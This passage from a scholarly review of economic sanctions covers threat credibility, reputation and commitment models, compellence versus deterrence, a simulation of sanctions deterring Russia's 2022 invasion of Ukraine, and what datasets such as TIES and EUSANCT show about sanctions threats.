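How much the sender wins depends on both sides' costs and patience. In one of Eaton and Engers's examples, each concession makes sanctions costlier for the sender, because it has more to lose, and less costly for the target. If the two governments are equally patient, the target can end up conceding until sanctions would hurt both equally. Suppose that before any concession sanctions would cost the sender 0.5 and the target 1, and that full compliance would raise the sender's cost by 0.5 and lower the target's by 0.5. The costs are equal, at 0.75, when the target is halfway to full compliance.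 If sanctions would hurt the sender at least as much as the target from the start, the target can avoid conceding anything. A more patient sender does better because it gives more weight to future compliance.

Eaton and Engers (1992) argue in *Sanctions* that the outcome depends on the relative toughness of the two sides, and that less harmful sanctions can sometimes be more effective. In the earlier version of the model, this happens because a target facing very harsh sanctions will readily meet somewhat lower demands. The sender can then settle for those without a fight, and has less reason to hold out for more.

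A target may hold out if it doubts that complying will end the sanctions, as the Libyan case illustrates. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 after Libya refused to hand over two Libyan suspects wanted by the United States and Britain for the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Hovi and colleagues cite one account that the Libyans believed Washington would block the lifting of sanctions even if they complied. The Council later promised in a resolution to suspend the sanctions once Libya surrendered the men, and Libya sent them to the Netherlands for trial. But Libya had itself proposed a trial in a country not party to the case, so the senders had conceded on the location as well as promising to suspend the sanctions.

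In *Sanctions as revelation regimes*, Verdier (2008) models a sender that can combine a promised reward with a threatened sanction. A target complies if the two together are worth more to it than the cost of complying. The sender can choose a package large enough for targets with low compliance costs but too small for the others, and so learn from the response which kind it faces. Even when one target defies such an offer, the policy as a whole may still be the best available. But Verdier assumes that the sender will keep its word to preserve its reputation with later targets, so his model does little for a sender whose own threat is in doubt.

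### When complying would not end the losses

Morgan and Miers left out a third kind of target, one that would rather yield than be sanctioned but, once sanctioned, would rather stand firm. They thought such a target peculiar because it could exist only if brief sanctions cost nearly as much as permanent ones. After finding little statistical support for the game's predictions, Morgan and Kobayashi suggested that such targets may be common.

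They argue that banning $3 million of annual trade does not cost $3 million every year, because companies find other customers, change their business or close. Most of the damage falls during this adjustment, and lifting the ban does not undo it, because a company with new contracts may have to pay again to return to its old partners. In the game, this means that α is close to 1. If α were 0.9, the yielding target above, with 4 at stake and a full cost of 10, would lose 9 by complying after sanctions were imposed and only 6 by standing firm. It would have yielded to a threat it believed, but it will not yield to the sanctions themselves. A sender that knows this gains nothing by imposing them, so a target that is aware of the sender's knowledge has no reason to believe the threat.

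Sanctions may still be worth imposing if they limit what the target can do. Kustra, in *Economic sanctions as deterrents and constraints*, models a target that must spend resources on the policy the sender dislikes. If sanctions make those resources scarcer, the target may have to scale back the policy enough to make up for the sender's lost trade. The sender's threat is then credible even if the target never complies. Such a sender may impose sanctions without threatening them first, since a warning only gives the target more time. Kustra notes that no threat preceded 34 percent of the sanctions cases in the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which covers 1945 to 2005.

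Adding such a benefit to the Morgan and Miers game can make a costly threat more likely to succeed. Suppose sanctions would cost the sender 8 but bring it a benefit worth 4 whenever the target stood firm. The sender's net loss from facing a firm target would be 4, and the threat would succeed 39 percent of the time instead of 18 percent. But the benefit is not guaranteed. Kustra also shows that sanctions on ordinary goods can lead a target to spend more on the disputed policy, which would add to the sender's loss.

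## Reputation and commitment as reasons to impose sanctions that hurt the sender

A threat to impose sanctions is not credible if the sender would lose more than it gained by carrying it out and would lose nothing by backing down. But governments sometimes impose sanctions at a loss to protect their reputation with later targets or to keep a public promise. They also accept losses in advance to show how much they care about a dispute.

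### Reputation with later targets

Suppose that carrying out the threat makes each later target 10 percentage points more likely to yield, and that each concession is worth 10 to the sender. Carrying it out then adds 1 to the expected value of each later dispute. Six later disputes would only offset the loss of 6, so the sender needs at least seven to gain overall.

This assumes that the sender values future gains as much as present ones. If each dispute counts for 10 percent less than the one before it, the sender needs eleven later disputes to make up for the loss. If each counts for 15 percent less, the later gains never add up to 6. A single later dispute worth more than 60 would also justify the loss on its own.

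Game theorists found a problem with this reasoning that the economist Reinhard Selten called the chain-store paradox. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982) describes a monopolist that faces possible rivals one after another. A rival that enters the market gains g (a number between 0 and 1) if the monopolist gives way and loses 1 − g if the monopolist fights. The monopolist loses 1 if it fights and gets 0 if it gives way. It does best when rivals stay out.

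When the last rival enters, the monopolist gives way because there are no later rivals to deter. The last rival therefore enters whatever happened before, so fighting the second-to-last rival deters nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, so even fighting the first would not deter the others. For a sender of sanctions, this would make reputation worthless however many disputes it expected, as long as everyone knew which would be the last.

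Kreps and Wilson escaped the paradox by adding a small doubt. Rivals now think there is a probability p that the monopolist actually benefits from fighting. An ordinary monopolist can exploit this doubt by fighting too, because giving way even once would reveal what it is. When n rivals remain, the next one stays out if

p > gⁿ.

If g is 0.5 and p is 0.1, rivals stay out until three remain. If p is 0.001, they stay out until nine remain. The monopolist would fight any early rival at a loss, but it rarely has to because rivals expect this.

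Reputation fails in the final disputes, and the number of those disputes does not depend on how many came before. A sender that expects a hundred similar disputes can therefore rely on its reputation in nearly all of them, while one that expects three may face resistance from the start. Reputation also protects the sender less when punishment barely outweighs the prize. If g is 0.9 and p is still 0.1, rivals start entering when 21 disputes remain. A major power that can absorb most of the harm from sanctions resembles these rivals.

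The results are the same if a single rival has repeated chances to enter, unless the monopolist is also unsure about the rival. In that case, both have a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson compare the outcome to a price war, in which each side accepts losses in the hope that the other will give up first. Two major powers that expect more disputes with each other are in much the same position, as they are in Drezner's model.

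### Whether targets respond to the sender's record

The reputation argument assumes that targets pay attention to how a sender treated others. In *Sending a Message*, Peterson (2013) tested this assumption on American sanctions threats from 1971 to 2000. He found strong evidence that targets were less likely to yield if the United States had recently backed down against another resisting target, and somewhat weaker evidence that they were more likely to yield if it had recently imposed sanctions on one.

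An earlier study, Kleinberg's *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (2008), found a similar pattern in 275 cases from the TIES dataset, which included other senders. She scored each sender from 0 to 1 on its record of carrying out threats against targets that resisted. When the score rose from an average of 0.69 to 0.86, the predicted chance that a threat would win a concession or a settlement rose from 29 to 38 percent.

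This increase of 9 points is close to the 10 in the example above, but a sender with a long history cannot improve its record that much with one decision. If the score is the share of resisted threats that the sender carried out, a sender that has carried out 14 of 20 would have a record of 71 percent after following through on the next one, or 67 percent after backing down. At Kleinberg's rate, that difference is worth less than 3 points in each later dispute, and the sender would need about 24 disputes to recover a loss of 6. The same decision would change a short record much more, so a new coalition has more to gain from following through than an established sender does. Recent decisions may count for more than this average implies, since Peterson's results concern recent behaviour.

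Two of Kleinberg's other results fit the theory less well. Targets did not respond to how the sender had treated them in the past, perhaps because most pairs of states had too few previous disputes. In trade disputes, targets made fewer concessions to senders with a strong record of imposing sanctions over trade, although they still made more to senders with a strong overall record. The result for trade records may be another selection effect, since a sender whose targets usually resist has more occasions to impose sanctions.

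The evidence on states that are not under threat is also mixed. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, examined whether other states changed their relations with the United States after it sanctioned a country that was near them or had a similar human rights record. He found no direct evidence that they did, though he thought his data might have missed the effect. But Peterson (2021), in *Sanctions and Third-party Compliance with US Foreign Policy Preferences*, found that relevant American sanctions were associated with lower exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) from other countries to the sanctioned state. This is weak evidence that exporters expected sanctions in unrelated disputes, because they may only have feared American penalties for trading with that state.

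### Past conduct or present interests

Some scholars doubt that a reputation for firmness matters. The political scientist Daryl Press argued that governments judge an opponent by its present power and interests. He studied European politics in the 1930s and US-Soviet relations during the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers had predicted what their opponents would do from whether those opponents had backed down in earlier crises.

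Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that governments use past conduct to help judge each other's interests. A state that backs down appears to care little about the issue, and others may remember this conclusion without mentioning the episode behind it. They also argue that Press studied the wrong period. During a crisis, leaders discuss new information such as troop movements, so past conduct matters more beforehand, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister cited British conduct over Suez and Rhodesia as reasons to think that Britain would not fight. A historian who looked only at discussions after the invasion would have found little trace of this reasoning. The inference proved wrong when Britain fought, but it had still influenced the decision to invade.

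Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their view on armed disputes between states from 1816 to 2001. After controlling for how often each country had been in disputes, they found that a country that had yielded without using force in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. The increase was about 60 percent when they excluded challenges from the state to which the country had yielded, so other states also seem to have drawn conclusions from its yielding. A change of leader did not remove the effect.

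These figures support the idea of reputation but also show its limits. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on such challenges. If sanctions work the same way, firmness in trade disputes may do little for a threat over weapons, and a sender can expect its reputation to help only in disputes that resemble the present one. The effect may also fade with time. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assume in their measure that the effect of an episode shrinks by a tenth of its original size each year. At that rate, with one comparable dispute a year, the sender in the opening example would gain only 5.5 in total and never recover its loss of 6.

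A state with a record of firmness does not always persuade its targets, either. Matthew Cebul and his co-authors note that Saddam Hussein rejected American demands in 1990–91 and again in 2002–03, although the United States had gone to war after the first refusal. In statistical research on threats, Todd Sechser found that following through "seems to carry few reputation benefits" and considerable reputation costs, according to an article from the University of Virginia. Press's view fits the Iraqi case well, but it explains less well why targets resisted more often after the United States had backed down against somebody else.

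### Tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a threat more credible. They can *tie their hands* by creating *audience costs*, which are penalties that domestic audiences impose if they fail to follow through. Or they can *sink costs* by doing something expensive beforehand, such as mobilising troops.

Audience costs are part of b, the loss from backing down. If the sender would lose more than 6 by breaking a public promise, it would rather impose the sanctions, even if it never faces another dispute. Promises to coalition partners can have the same effect. Suppose that targets who believe the threat give in 60 percent of the time, and that a concession is worth 10 to the sender. The promise is then worth 3.6 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6), so even a sender with modest stakes may want to make it. But in the 40 percent of disputes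 where the target refuses anyway, the sender must either impose sanctions at a loss of 6 or suffer the greater loss from breaking its promise.

If the penalty for breaking its promise were only 3, this sender would not follow through, but it could still make the promise as a bluff. Targets would learn to test such promises. If bluffers are common, targets yield just often enough that bluffing gains nothing. Here they yield 23 percent of the time, which makes a bluffer's expected gain and expected penalty both about 2.3. Senders that would impose sanctions then face more refusals and have to impose them more often. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) finds this pattern in a model of military threats. Audience costs can lead to war when they are large, because they force a half-hearted state to fight, and when they are small, because they encourage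 challengers to test a state that turns out to be determined.

The size of audience costs therefore matters. Sawada and colleagues cite many studies that found evidence consistent with audience costs, but say there is less evidence that the costs are usually large enough to bind a government. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, used the sender's level of democracy as a stand-in for audience costs, reasoning that voters can punish an elected leader for an empty threat. They found that threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the sender was more democratic. This could be because imposed sanctions do worse for such senders, so it does not prove that promises make threats more effective. Kleinberg found no effect of the sender's democracy on whether threats succeeded, but 88 percent of her cases had democratic senders, which left few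 others for comparison.

Legislation can bind a government more firmly than a speech. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the American threat to sanction states seeking nuclear weapons became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began to impose such sanctions regularly. In his account, sanctions failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but deterred other states from starting their own. Because the laws and regular sanctions began at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from legal commitment and how much from reputation.

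### Sinking costs

Spending money on a signal in advance does not make backing down any worse, and the sender that would lose 6 by imposing sanctions would still lose 6. Such spending can help only a sender that is willing to carry out its threat but cannot convince the target. With the numbers above, a bluffer would gain 6 on average (0.6 × 10) if everyone believed it, so the determined sender must spend about 6 to set itself apart. That money is gone even if the target yields at once, which is why Fearon found that tying hands gives leaders a higher payoff on average.

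Sawada and colleagues show that a prior commitment can let a government send the signal with much less harm to itself. In their model, a government decides how it will signal before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute. It might adopt a rule that requires a visible action if its stakes turn out to be high and no action if they turn out to be low. The rule prevents a government with low stakes from copying the signal, so the action only has to be noticeable, and the government can choose whichever one hurts it least. It commits only to the signal and remains free to back down later.

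This can reverse the meaning of the signal. The rule that hurts the government least reserves the costly action for whichever case is less likely. If the government's stakes will probably be high, it should take the action only when they turn out to be low, and an opponent should read inaction as a sign of resolve. The commitment also leaves the government better off than small audience costs would, with a lower risk of war, but audience costs large enough to stop bluffing give it a higher payoff than the commitment does.

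Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws or automated systems to enforce such a rule, and cite the American military's graded alert levels as a partial precedent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviet Union would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert, though staying on alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. A legislature could write a similar rule for sanctions, for example by requiring the government to buy from other suppliers once it judged a dispute to be vital. But a government that wants to bluff has a reason to call every dispute vital. Unless an independent body decides, or the rule depends on facts that outsiders can check, the target still has to take the government's word that the dispute is vital.

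Slantchev points out that military measures often sink costs and tie hands at once. Stockpiling a product that the target supplies has a similar double effect, because it costs money now and reduces c_S later. In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that sunk costs and tied hands improved credibility when the costs were high, while what he calls reducible costs did so even when they were low. A stockpile may be a reducible cost, since the sender gets more use out of it if sanctions cut off supplies.

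### Threatening and then backing down

In the early 1990s the United States repeatedly threatened to end China's normal trade status unless it improved its human rights record. China refused, and the United States renewed the status every year. An American business council had estimated that ending it could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. In May 1994 President Clinton announced that he would renew the status unconditionally. Kleinberg treats this as a typical case of empty threats, and quotes an economist who wrote two years later that the world assumed the United States was "unwilling to back its interests".

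Peterson's results suggest that such retreats make later targets more likely to resist, though they do not show how long the damage lasts. Suppose each dispute is over a concession worth 10, a bluff has a 20 percent chance of winning it, and a failed bluff makes each later target 10 percentage points less likely to yield. On average, the sender gains 2 from the bluff and loses 0.8 in each later dispute, so bluffing is worthwhile only if it expects no more than two of them. A sender with few comparable disputes ahead therefore has little reason to carry out a costly threat and little to lose by bluffing, which gives its targets good reason to doubt its threats.

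Imposing sanctions does not always protect a reputation either. Research by Peksen and Peterson, summarised in LSE's *The US is more likely to impose sanctions on countries that have poor allies*, found that the United States became less likely to impose sanctions as the target's allies grew richer. They suggest that Washington hesitates when the target could withstand the sanctions and make the United States look powerless. Weak or uneven penalties carry a similar risk. Turkey, India and China all bought the same Russian missiles, and could compare how Washington treated each of them afterwards.

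A sender that expects to back down can avoid damaging its credibility by not making the threat. After Russia sent troops into Georgia in August 2008, the European Union briefly considered threatening sanctions but made no threat. Russia was the EU's main supplier of natural gas, and support for sanctions among EU members was weak. Kleinberg thinks this was wise, because Russia would probably have called the bluff and the EU's next threat would have been harder to believe.

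## Threats before a violation and demands after it: theory and simulation

Russian troops were already in Georgia when the European Union considered threatening sanctions in 2008, so the threat would have had to make them leave. That is usually harder than keeping an army from crossing a border. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word *compellence* for the harder task and explained the difference in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

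### Why deterring is usually easier

A deterrent threat leaves the next move to the target. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across a road has already made the threat, and an oncoming driver must decide whether to crash. Someone who wants to make a parked car move has to start driving at it, and can still stop. Similarly, a sender that wants to prevent an invasion can prepare sanctions and wait, but one that wants an army to leave often has to impose them first and keep them in force until the army goes. The sender then bears the economic costs from the first day, so it can use only sanctions it could sustain for as long as the target might hold out.

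Giving way to compellence is also more visible than giving way to deterrence. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from seizing Quemoy, a small island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, but the Soviet Union could not pretend in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. A target that complies with a public demand loses some reputation along with the thing in dispute, which raises its stakes. Schelling saw some advantage in private or vague demands for this reason, although a target may then not know what would satisfy the sender.

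A demand to withdraw needs a deadline, unlike a threat meant to prevent an invasion, because otherwise the target can keep postponing its withdrawal. The deadline must leave the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. The sender must also specify how far the target has to withdraw and be able to maintain the pressure for as long as the withdrawal would take.

Finally, the target must believe that complying will spare it from punishment. A sender practising deterrence demonstrates this every day that it leaves a compliant target alone. A sender demanding a withdrawal must promise not to make a second demand, and the target can test that promise only by giving way. Libya, for example, doubted whether Washington would ever lift the Lockerbie sanctions.

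Economic compellence can still work under the right conditions. In 1945 French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and France said it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the United States would stop supplying the French army until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the pressure worked. The demand was precise and limited to one place, and stopping the supplies probably did the United States little harm, but few senders have such an advantage over a major power.

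### After a violation

Some violations, unlike the occupation of a province, cannot be reversed. A government cannot unlearn the results of a forbidden weapons test or of training a forbidden AI model. This affects whether the sender will carry out its threat. In the first section's example, sanctions costing 30 were worth imposing because they brought an expected gain of 10 and avoided a loss of 25 from backing down. If the violation cannot be undone, the gain of 10 disappears, and the sender backs down because sanctions would cost 30 to avoid a loss of 25.

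A target can work this out before it acts. A sender most needs to deter irreversible acts because, as Schelling notes, it gets no second chance. But costly threats against such acts also depend most on the sender's reputation or on a commitment it cannot easily break.

After the violation, a sender can still try to get the reversible part undone. This requires sanctions that start immediately, a believable promise to lift them when the target complies, and a demand the target can meet. A sender that insists on full restoration may get no concessions at all. In *Lose-Lose*, a chapter on the sanctions in the Russo-Ukrainian war, Drezner adds that abandoning a policy does a government more political harm than never adopting it. He finds that states have hardly ever given up territory because of sanctions.

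If the sender wants to prevent further steps, it can return to deterrence by threatening sanctions that apply only if the target goes further. It must hold some measures back, because a target that already faces every available sanction has nothing more to fear. It must also specify which steps would trigger sanctions, because the target could otherwise use the *salami tactics* Schelling describes, advancing in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. The more a response would hurt the sender, the larger the steps the target can risk. Stopping a continuous forbidden activity, such as an occupation or a blockade, is closer to compellence, because the target has to change what it is doing.

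A sender may instead punish the violation to warn other states. Schelling writes that reprisals cannot undo the deed but "can make the books show a net loss". The target has to lose more from the sanctions than it gained from the violation, and other states have to see this. The sender does not need to make a demand, and lifting the sanctions early may weaken the warning. Punishing as a warning conflicts with using sanctions to get the violation reversed, because a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to give anything back.

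### A simulation of the 2022 invasion

*Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) estimates how much a contingent threat made in 2021 could have reduced the chance of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It combines a model of diplomatic bargaining with a model of world trade.

In the bargaining model, Russia and Ukraine negotiate over a transfer from one to the other, measured in consumption, and fight if the talks fail. War would cost each country some consumption, which the trade model can estimate. It would also bring each leader a further gain or loss that only that leader knows. The researchers assume that the two countries together always do better under peace, so there is always a deal that would suit both. But each leader can get better terms by understating how much war would hurt, and if both do so too much, the talks collapse. If L_R and L_U are the consumption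 that Russia and Ukraine would lose in a war, the best available negotiating procedure gives

chance of peace = (L_R + L_U)² / η²,

up to a maximum of 1. The number η measures how widely the leaders' private gains and losses can vary. Peace is more likely when the two countries together have more to lose.

The trade model calculates each country's consumption in peace and in war, using trade data from 1995 to 2021. Mayer and colleagues based the simulated war on the real one between Russia and Ukraine. Casualties reduce the labour force by 1.95 percent in Ukraine and 1.38 percent in Russia. They set the damage to productivity using estimates that the real war cost Ukraine 31 percent of its GDP and Russia 0.16 percent. Trade between the two countries falls by 85 percent and their trade with everyone else by 15 percent, which are the average declines in a study of wars since 1870.

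Nobody can observe η, so the researchers chose the value that makes peace certain in 1995. The year before, Russia, the United States and Britain had signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine security assurances in return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. With this value, the chance of peace stays close to 100 percent until 2014 and then drops to 94 percent by 2021. In the model, this drop occurs mainly because Ukraine halved its imports from Russia after the annexation of Crimea. A war would then have disrupted less of Ukraine's trade, so Ukraine had less reason to make concessions. The change reduced Ukraine's wartime losses by nearly two percentage points of consumption but raised the chance of war by more than five percentage points.

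Mayer and colleagues compared exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods to Russia between 2017 and 2024, and estimated that sanctions cut trade in the targeted goods by about 64 percent. They then added these cuts to the imagined war, as if the EU, the United States and six other countries had announced them in 2021.

| Sanctions that Russia expects if it goes to war | Modelled chance of peace in 2021 |
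|---|---|
| No new ones | 94% |
| Those on the goods targeted in 2022 | 97.5% |
| Those on the goods targeted by 2024 | Nearly 100% |

By the formula, a 94 percent chance of peace means that the two countries' combined losses are about 3 percent below their 1995 level, so the threatened 2024 package only has to make up that difference to have this effect. It would also have improved Ukraine's bargaining position. For every extra $1 billion Russia stood to lose in a war, Ukraine's average transfer to keep the peace would have fallen by $500 million.

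Imposing the same sanctions in peace as well as in war slightly lowers the chance of peace. Russia's restraint depends on how much less it would consume in war than in peace. Suppose it would consume 100 in peace and 92 in war. Sanctions that apply only in war might lower the 92 to 90, so war would reduce consumption by 10 instead of 8. If they also applied in peacetime, they might lower the 100 to 97, and war would then reduce consumption by only 7. A country already cut off from Western goods relies more on its own, so war has less trade left to disrupt. Mayer and colleagues give a similar explanation for the failure of the 2014 sanctions, which Russia faced whether or not it went further.

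### What the simulation leaves out

The largest limitation is that the model assumes Russia believes the threat. It leaves out the decisions and losses of the countries imposing sanctions, so it estimates what a credible threat would have achieved, but not whether this one could have been credible. If Russia had seen only an even chance of facing the 2024 package, and so counted half of the added loss, the formula gives a rough estimate of 97 percent for the chance of peace.

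The near-certainty of peace under the 2024 package also depends on the assumption about 1995. If the true chance of peace that year was 90 percent, every figure falls by a tenth, to about 85 percent without a new threat and 90 percent with the 2024 package. The threat would still have helped, but a substantial risk of war would have remained.

The formula also adds the two countries' losses together, so harm to Ukraine prevents war as effectively as equal harm to Russia. This fits a war that begins when talks break down better than an invasion that one government had long wanted. A model that gave the war only a 6 percent chance may have missed much of what caused it. HEC Lausanne, the University of Lausanne's business school, grants in *How sanctions imposed by third countries could prevent war* (2026) that nobody will ever settle the question definitively. Its summary lists financial restrictions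 among the sanctions, but the simulation includes only restrictions on trade in goods.

### The SWIFT threat after 2014

Some American officials believe that a threat restrained Russia once before. In August 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea and backed separatists in eastern Ukraine, Britain asked European leaders to consider cutting Russian banks off from SWIFT, the Belgian-based network through which banks send each other payment instructions. Russia's former finance minister Alexei Kudrin forecast that this could shrink the country's economy by 5 percent (Shagina, 2021, *How Disastrous Would Disconnection From SWIFT Be for Russia?*). Western governments did not do it because they feared for their companies' investments in Russia, Europe's gas supply and the wider financial system, according to the former US sanctions official Adam M. Smith (2022, *SWIFT and Certain Punishment for Russia?*).

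The threat might have discouraged a further advance, though it was not going to return Crimea. Drezner reports that Obama administration officials later credited it with discouraging one. Wong and Crowley (2022) report in *Will Biden's Sanctions Hold Him Back in Ukraine?* that others made the broader claim that the sanctions as a whole had stopped Russian forces from going further. A senior official repeated that view in a press call published by the White House (2022), but added that "we'll never know the counterfactual".

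Russia's central bank set up a rival messaging system in 2014, which carried a fifth of domestic transfers by 2021. This is evidence that Moscow took the danger of a cut-off seriously, but not that it gave up any military plans because of it. Russia had good reason to doubt the threat, since the United States and Germany, whose banks exchanged the most messages with Russian banks, stood to lose the most. Drezner considers the officials' claim hard to verify and points out that any restraint was short-lived. Leaving the threat unused for years also gave Russia time to reduce the damage a cut-off would do.

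### The threats of 2021 and 2022

Before the full-scale invasion, Western governments roughly followed the simulation's recommendation and threatened sanctions if there was a further attack. In December, the European Council's *Conclusions* (2021) promised "massive consequences and severe cost" but named no measures. Roll Call (2021) reported that the senior US diplomat Victoria Nuland described the planned sanctions to senators in a classified briefing but declined to do so in public. American officials were more specific in January, saying they would "start at the top of the escalation ladder", with severe financial sanctions and export controls on technology for industries such as aerospace and artificial intelligence.

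In the simulation, Russia knows exactly which sanctions are coming and is certain that they will come. In reality, Russia could see that the senders had not agreed on a list. *The EU's unforgivable failure*, a critique by the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that EU leaders asked their diplomatic service for options in June 2021 but that it had produced no paper six months later. Many European diplomats thought it impossible or unwise to design sanctions before knowing what Russia would do. The senders also could not have announced the 2024 package in 2021, because they extended their lists to that length only after two years of war.

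The senders also revealed which costs they wanted to avoid. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *U.S. sanctions aimed at Russia could take a wide toll* reported that officials did not plan to target Russian oil and gas, partly because of petrol prices at home. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Unlikely to Kick Russia Off SWIFT* (2022) reported that, six days before the invasion, a White House adviser said the first package would "probably not" include cutting Russia off from SWIFT. Leaving out oil does not undermine the simulated result, because the 2024 package works without an oil ban, but it gave Russia reason to wonder which other sanctions the senders would find too costly.

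The senders took some steps to make the threat more believable. The United States looked for gas producers that could replace most of what Europe might lose if Russia stopped the flow through Ukraine, which would have lowered the senders' costs. According to Pasquali (2022), a Senate bill would have required sanctions on at least three of twelve named Russian banks if war broke out. Officials pointed to falling Russian markets as a sign of how severe the sanctions would be, though investors may have been just as afraid of the war.

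Smith proposed publishing in advance the exact sanctions and what Russia had to do to avoid them. He said no sanctions programme had ever done this. It would have made the threat much less vague, but it would also have shown Russia what to protect. After the invasion, governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Drezner writes that Russian officials had moved assets out of the United States and did not expect Europe to join in. The freeze could not have deterred Russia, which did not foresee it, but if governments had announced it beforehand, Russia might have moved more of the money.

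Even a fully credible threat might have failed. Russian economic officials warned Putin a month before the invasion that sanctions would be severe, and he went ahead. Drezner doubts that any purely economic threat would have stopped him, because control of Ukraine was his highest priority. In the terms used here, v_T may have been greater than c_T. Many of the American officials who prepared the sanctions had similar doubts, according to Fortune (2022), but President Biden had ruled out sending troops and they had few other options.

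When the invasion began, some officials in the sender states hoped that economic pain would make Putin stop the war. Within weeks they expected a long conflict, and by the spring they described the sanctions mainly as a way to deny Russia weapons and money. Drezner thinks the sanctions may still have discouraged other states from seizing territory. That would be an important success, but as hard to prove as the one officials claimed for 2014.

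## What datasets of past threats and sanctions show

Drezner's paradox is that states threaten adversaries more readily than allies, but allies concede more. Comparisons of hundreds of disputes in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions support the first claim better than the second. When targets concede to a threat, they usually do so before sanctions begin. But very few of the recorded threats would have cost the sender much to carry out, so these datasets provide little evidence about costly threats.

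### Counting cases and successes

Until 2006 most statistical research relied on a collection of cases by Hufbauer, Schott and their colleague Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this measure, 34 percent of the sanctions up to 1990 succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the same cases and accepted only about 5 percent as successes. Drezner points out that only five of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage, and that four of those were complete successes. Elliott told him that there were many more such cases "that we have missed".

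The TIES dataset was meant to fill this gap. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its current version, which has 1,412 cases. The sender imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened to in the other 567. The researchers searched news archives for words such as "embargo" and wrote a summary of each dispute, which coders then turned into numbers. A case needs a sender, a target and a demand, but the threat can be vague, as long as it raises the possibility of sanctions and names the behaviour the sender objects to.

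Nearly half of the cases are purely about trade. About half ended within a year, and the average length was 2.4 years, compared with 6.4 in the older collection. Embargoes like the one on Cuba are famous partly because they have lasted so long, which means a list of famous cases makes sanctions look slower and less successful than they usually are.

The success rate in TIES depends on what counts as success and on how one treats the 388 cases that were ongoing or had no known outcome.

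| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives way fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The same, plus negotiated settlements | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender does better than the target, in the coders' judgement | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The success rate for the same disputes can therefore be anywhere from 27 to 56 percent, depending on how success is defined. The wider definitions count negotiated settlements as successes, which is not obviously wrong, but the sender normally gives something up in a settlement too. The coders often gave different scores on a ten-point scale for how well each side had done, though they usually agreed on which side had done better.

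Two other datasets cover more recent years. The Global Sanctions Data Base, first published in 2020, records only sanctions that took effect, so it cannot show how often threats succeed. The EUSANCT dataset covers threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United States and the United Nations from 1989 to 2015.

### Whether senders threaten adversaries more

Morgan and Kobayashi looked at every pair of states in every year from 1945 to 2005 to see whether senders single out adversaries. A list of sanctions cannot show this because it leaves out the pairs between which nothing happened. Counting each pair once in each direction gave them about 850,000 observations. They measured political closeness by how similar two states' alliances were, on a scale from −1 to 1.

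States with dissimilar alliances were clearly more likely to threaten each other, even after controlling for trade, democracy, distance, the threatening state's wealth and any ongoing military dispute. For a state with a one-in-a-thousand chance of threatening another in a given year, the estimated chance would be about four in a thousand if the two states' alliances were half a point less similar.

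In simple counts, however, allies are frequent targets. Walentek and colleagues could determine whether sender and target were allied in 1,058 of the TIES cases, and in 66 percent of those the two were formal allies. Even if none of the remaining cases involved allies, allies would still be about half of the total. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, are among the five most frequent targets.

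These findings are compatible because the total number of threats between allies can be large even though an ally is less likely to be threatened than an adversary with similar trade. Allies trade heavily with each other and have many small disputes, while most pairs of states with dissimilar alliances have few dealings they could threaten to cut off. Drezner's claim is about the likelihood of a threat at similar levels of trade, and the evidence supports it. But two states may have dissimilar alliances without expecting to quarrel, so the result does not show that conflict expectations are the reason for the difference.

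It is less clear whether senders also spare allies from actual sanctions. *Discriminatory coercion* (Schneider, Weber and Invernizzi 2025) uses EUSANCT to study which countries were under American and EU sanctions in each year from 1989 to 2015. Other things being equal, the odds that a country was under American sanctions were 84 percent lower if it had a defence pact with the United States. This result reversed among countries that had done something likely to provoke sanctions, such as violating human rights or enriching uranium. It also reversed for sanctions that the president ordered without Congress.

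Countries that had a defence pact with at least one EU member state had higher odds of EU sanctions. This may be due more to how the measure defines an ally than to how the EU treats its allies. Several of the countries counted as allies are former colonies, such as Gabon and the Central African Republic, and a pact with one member does not make a country a close partner of the whole EU.

### Whether allies concede more

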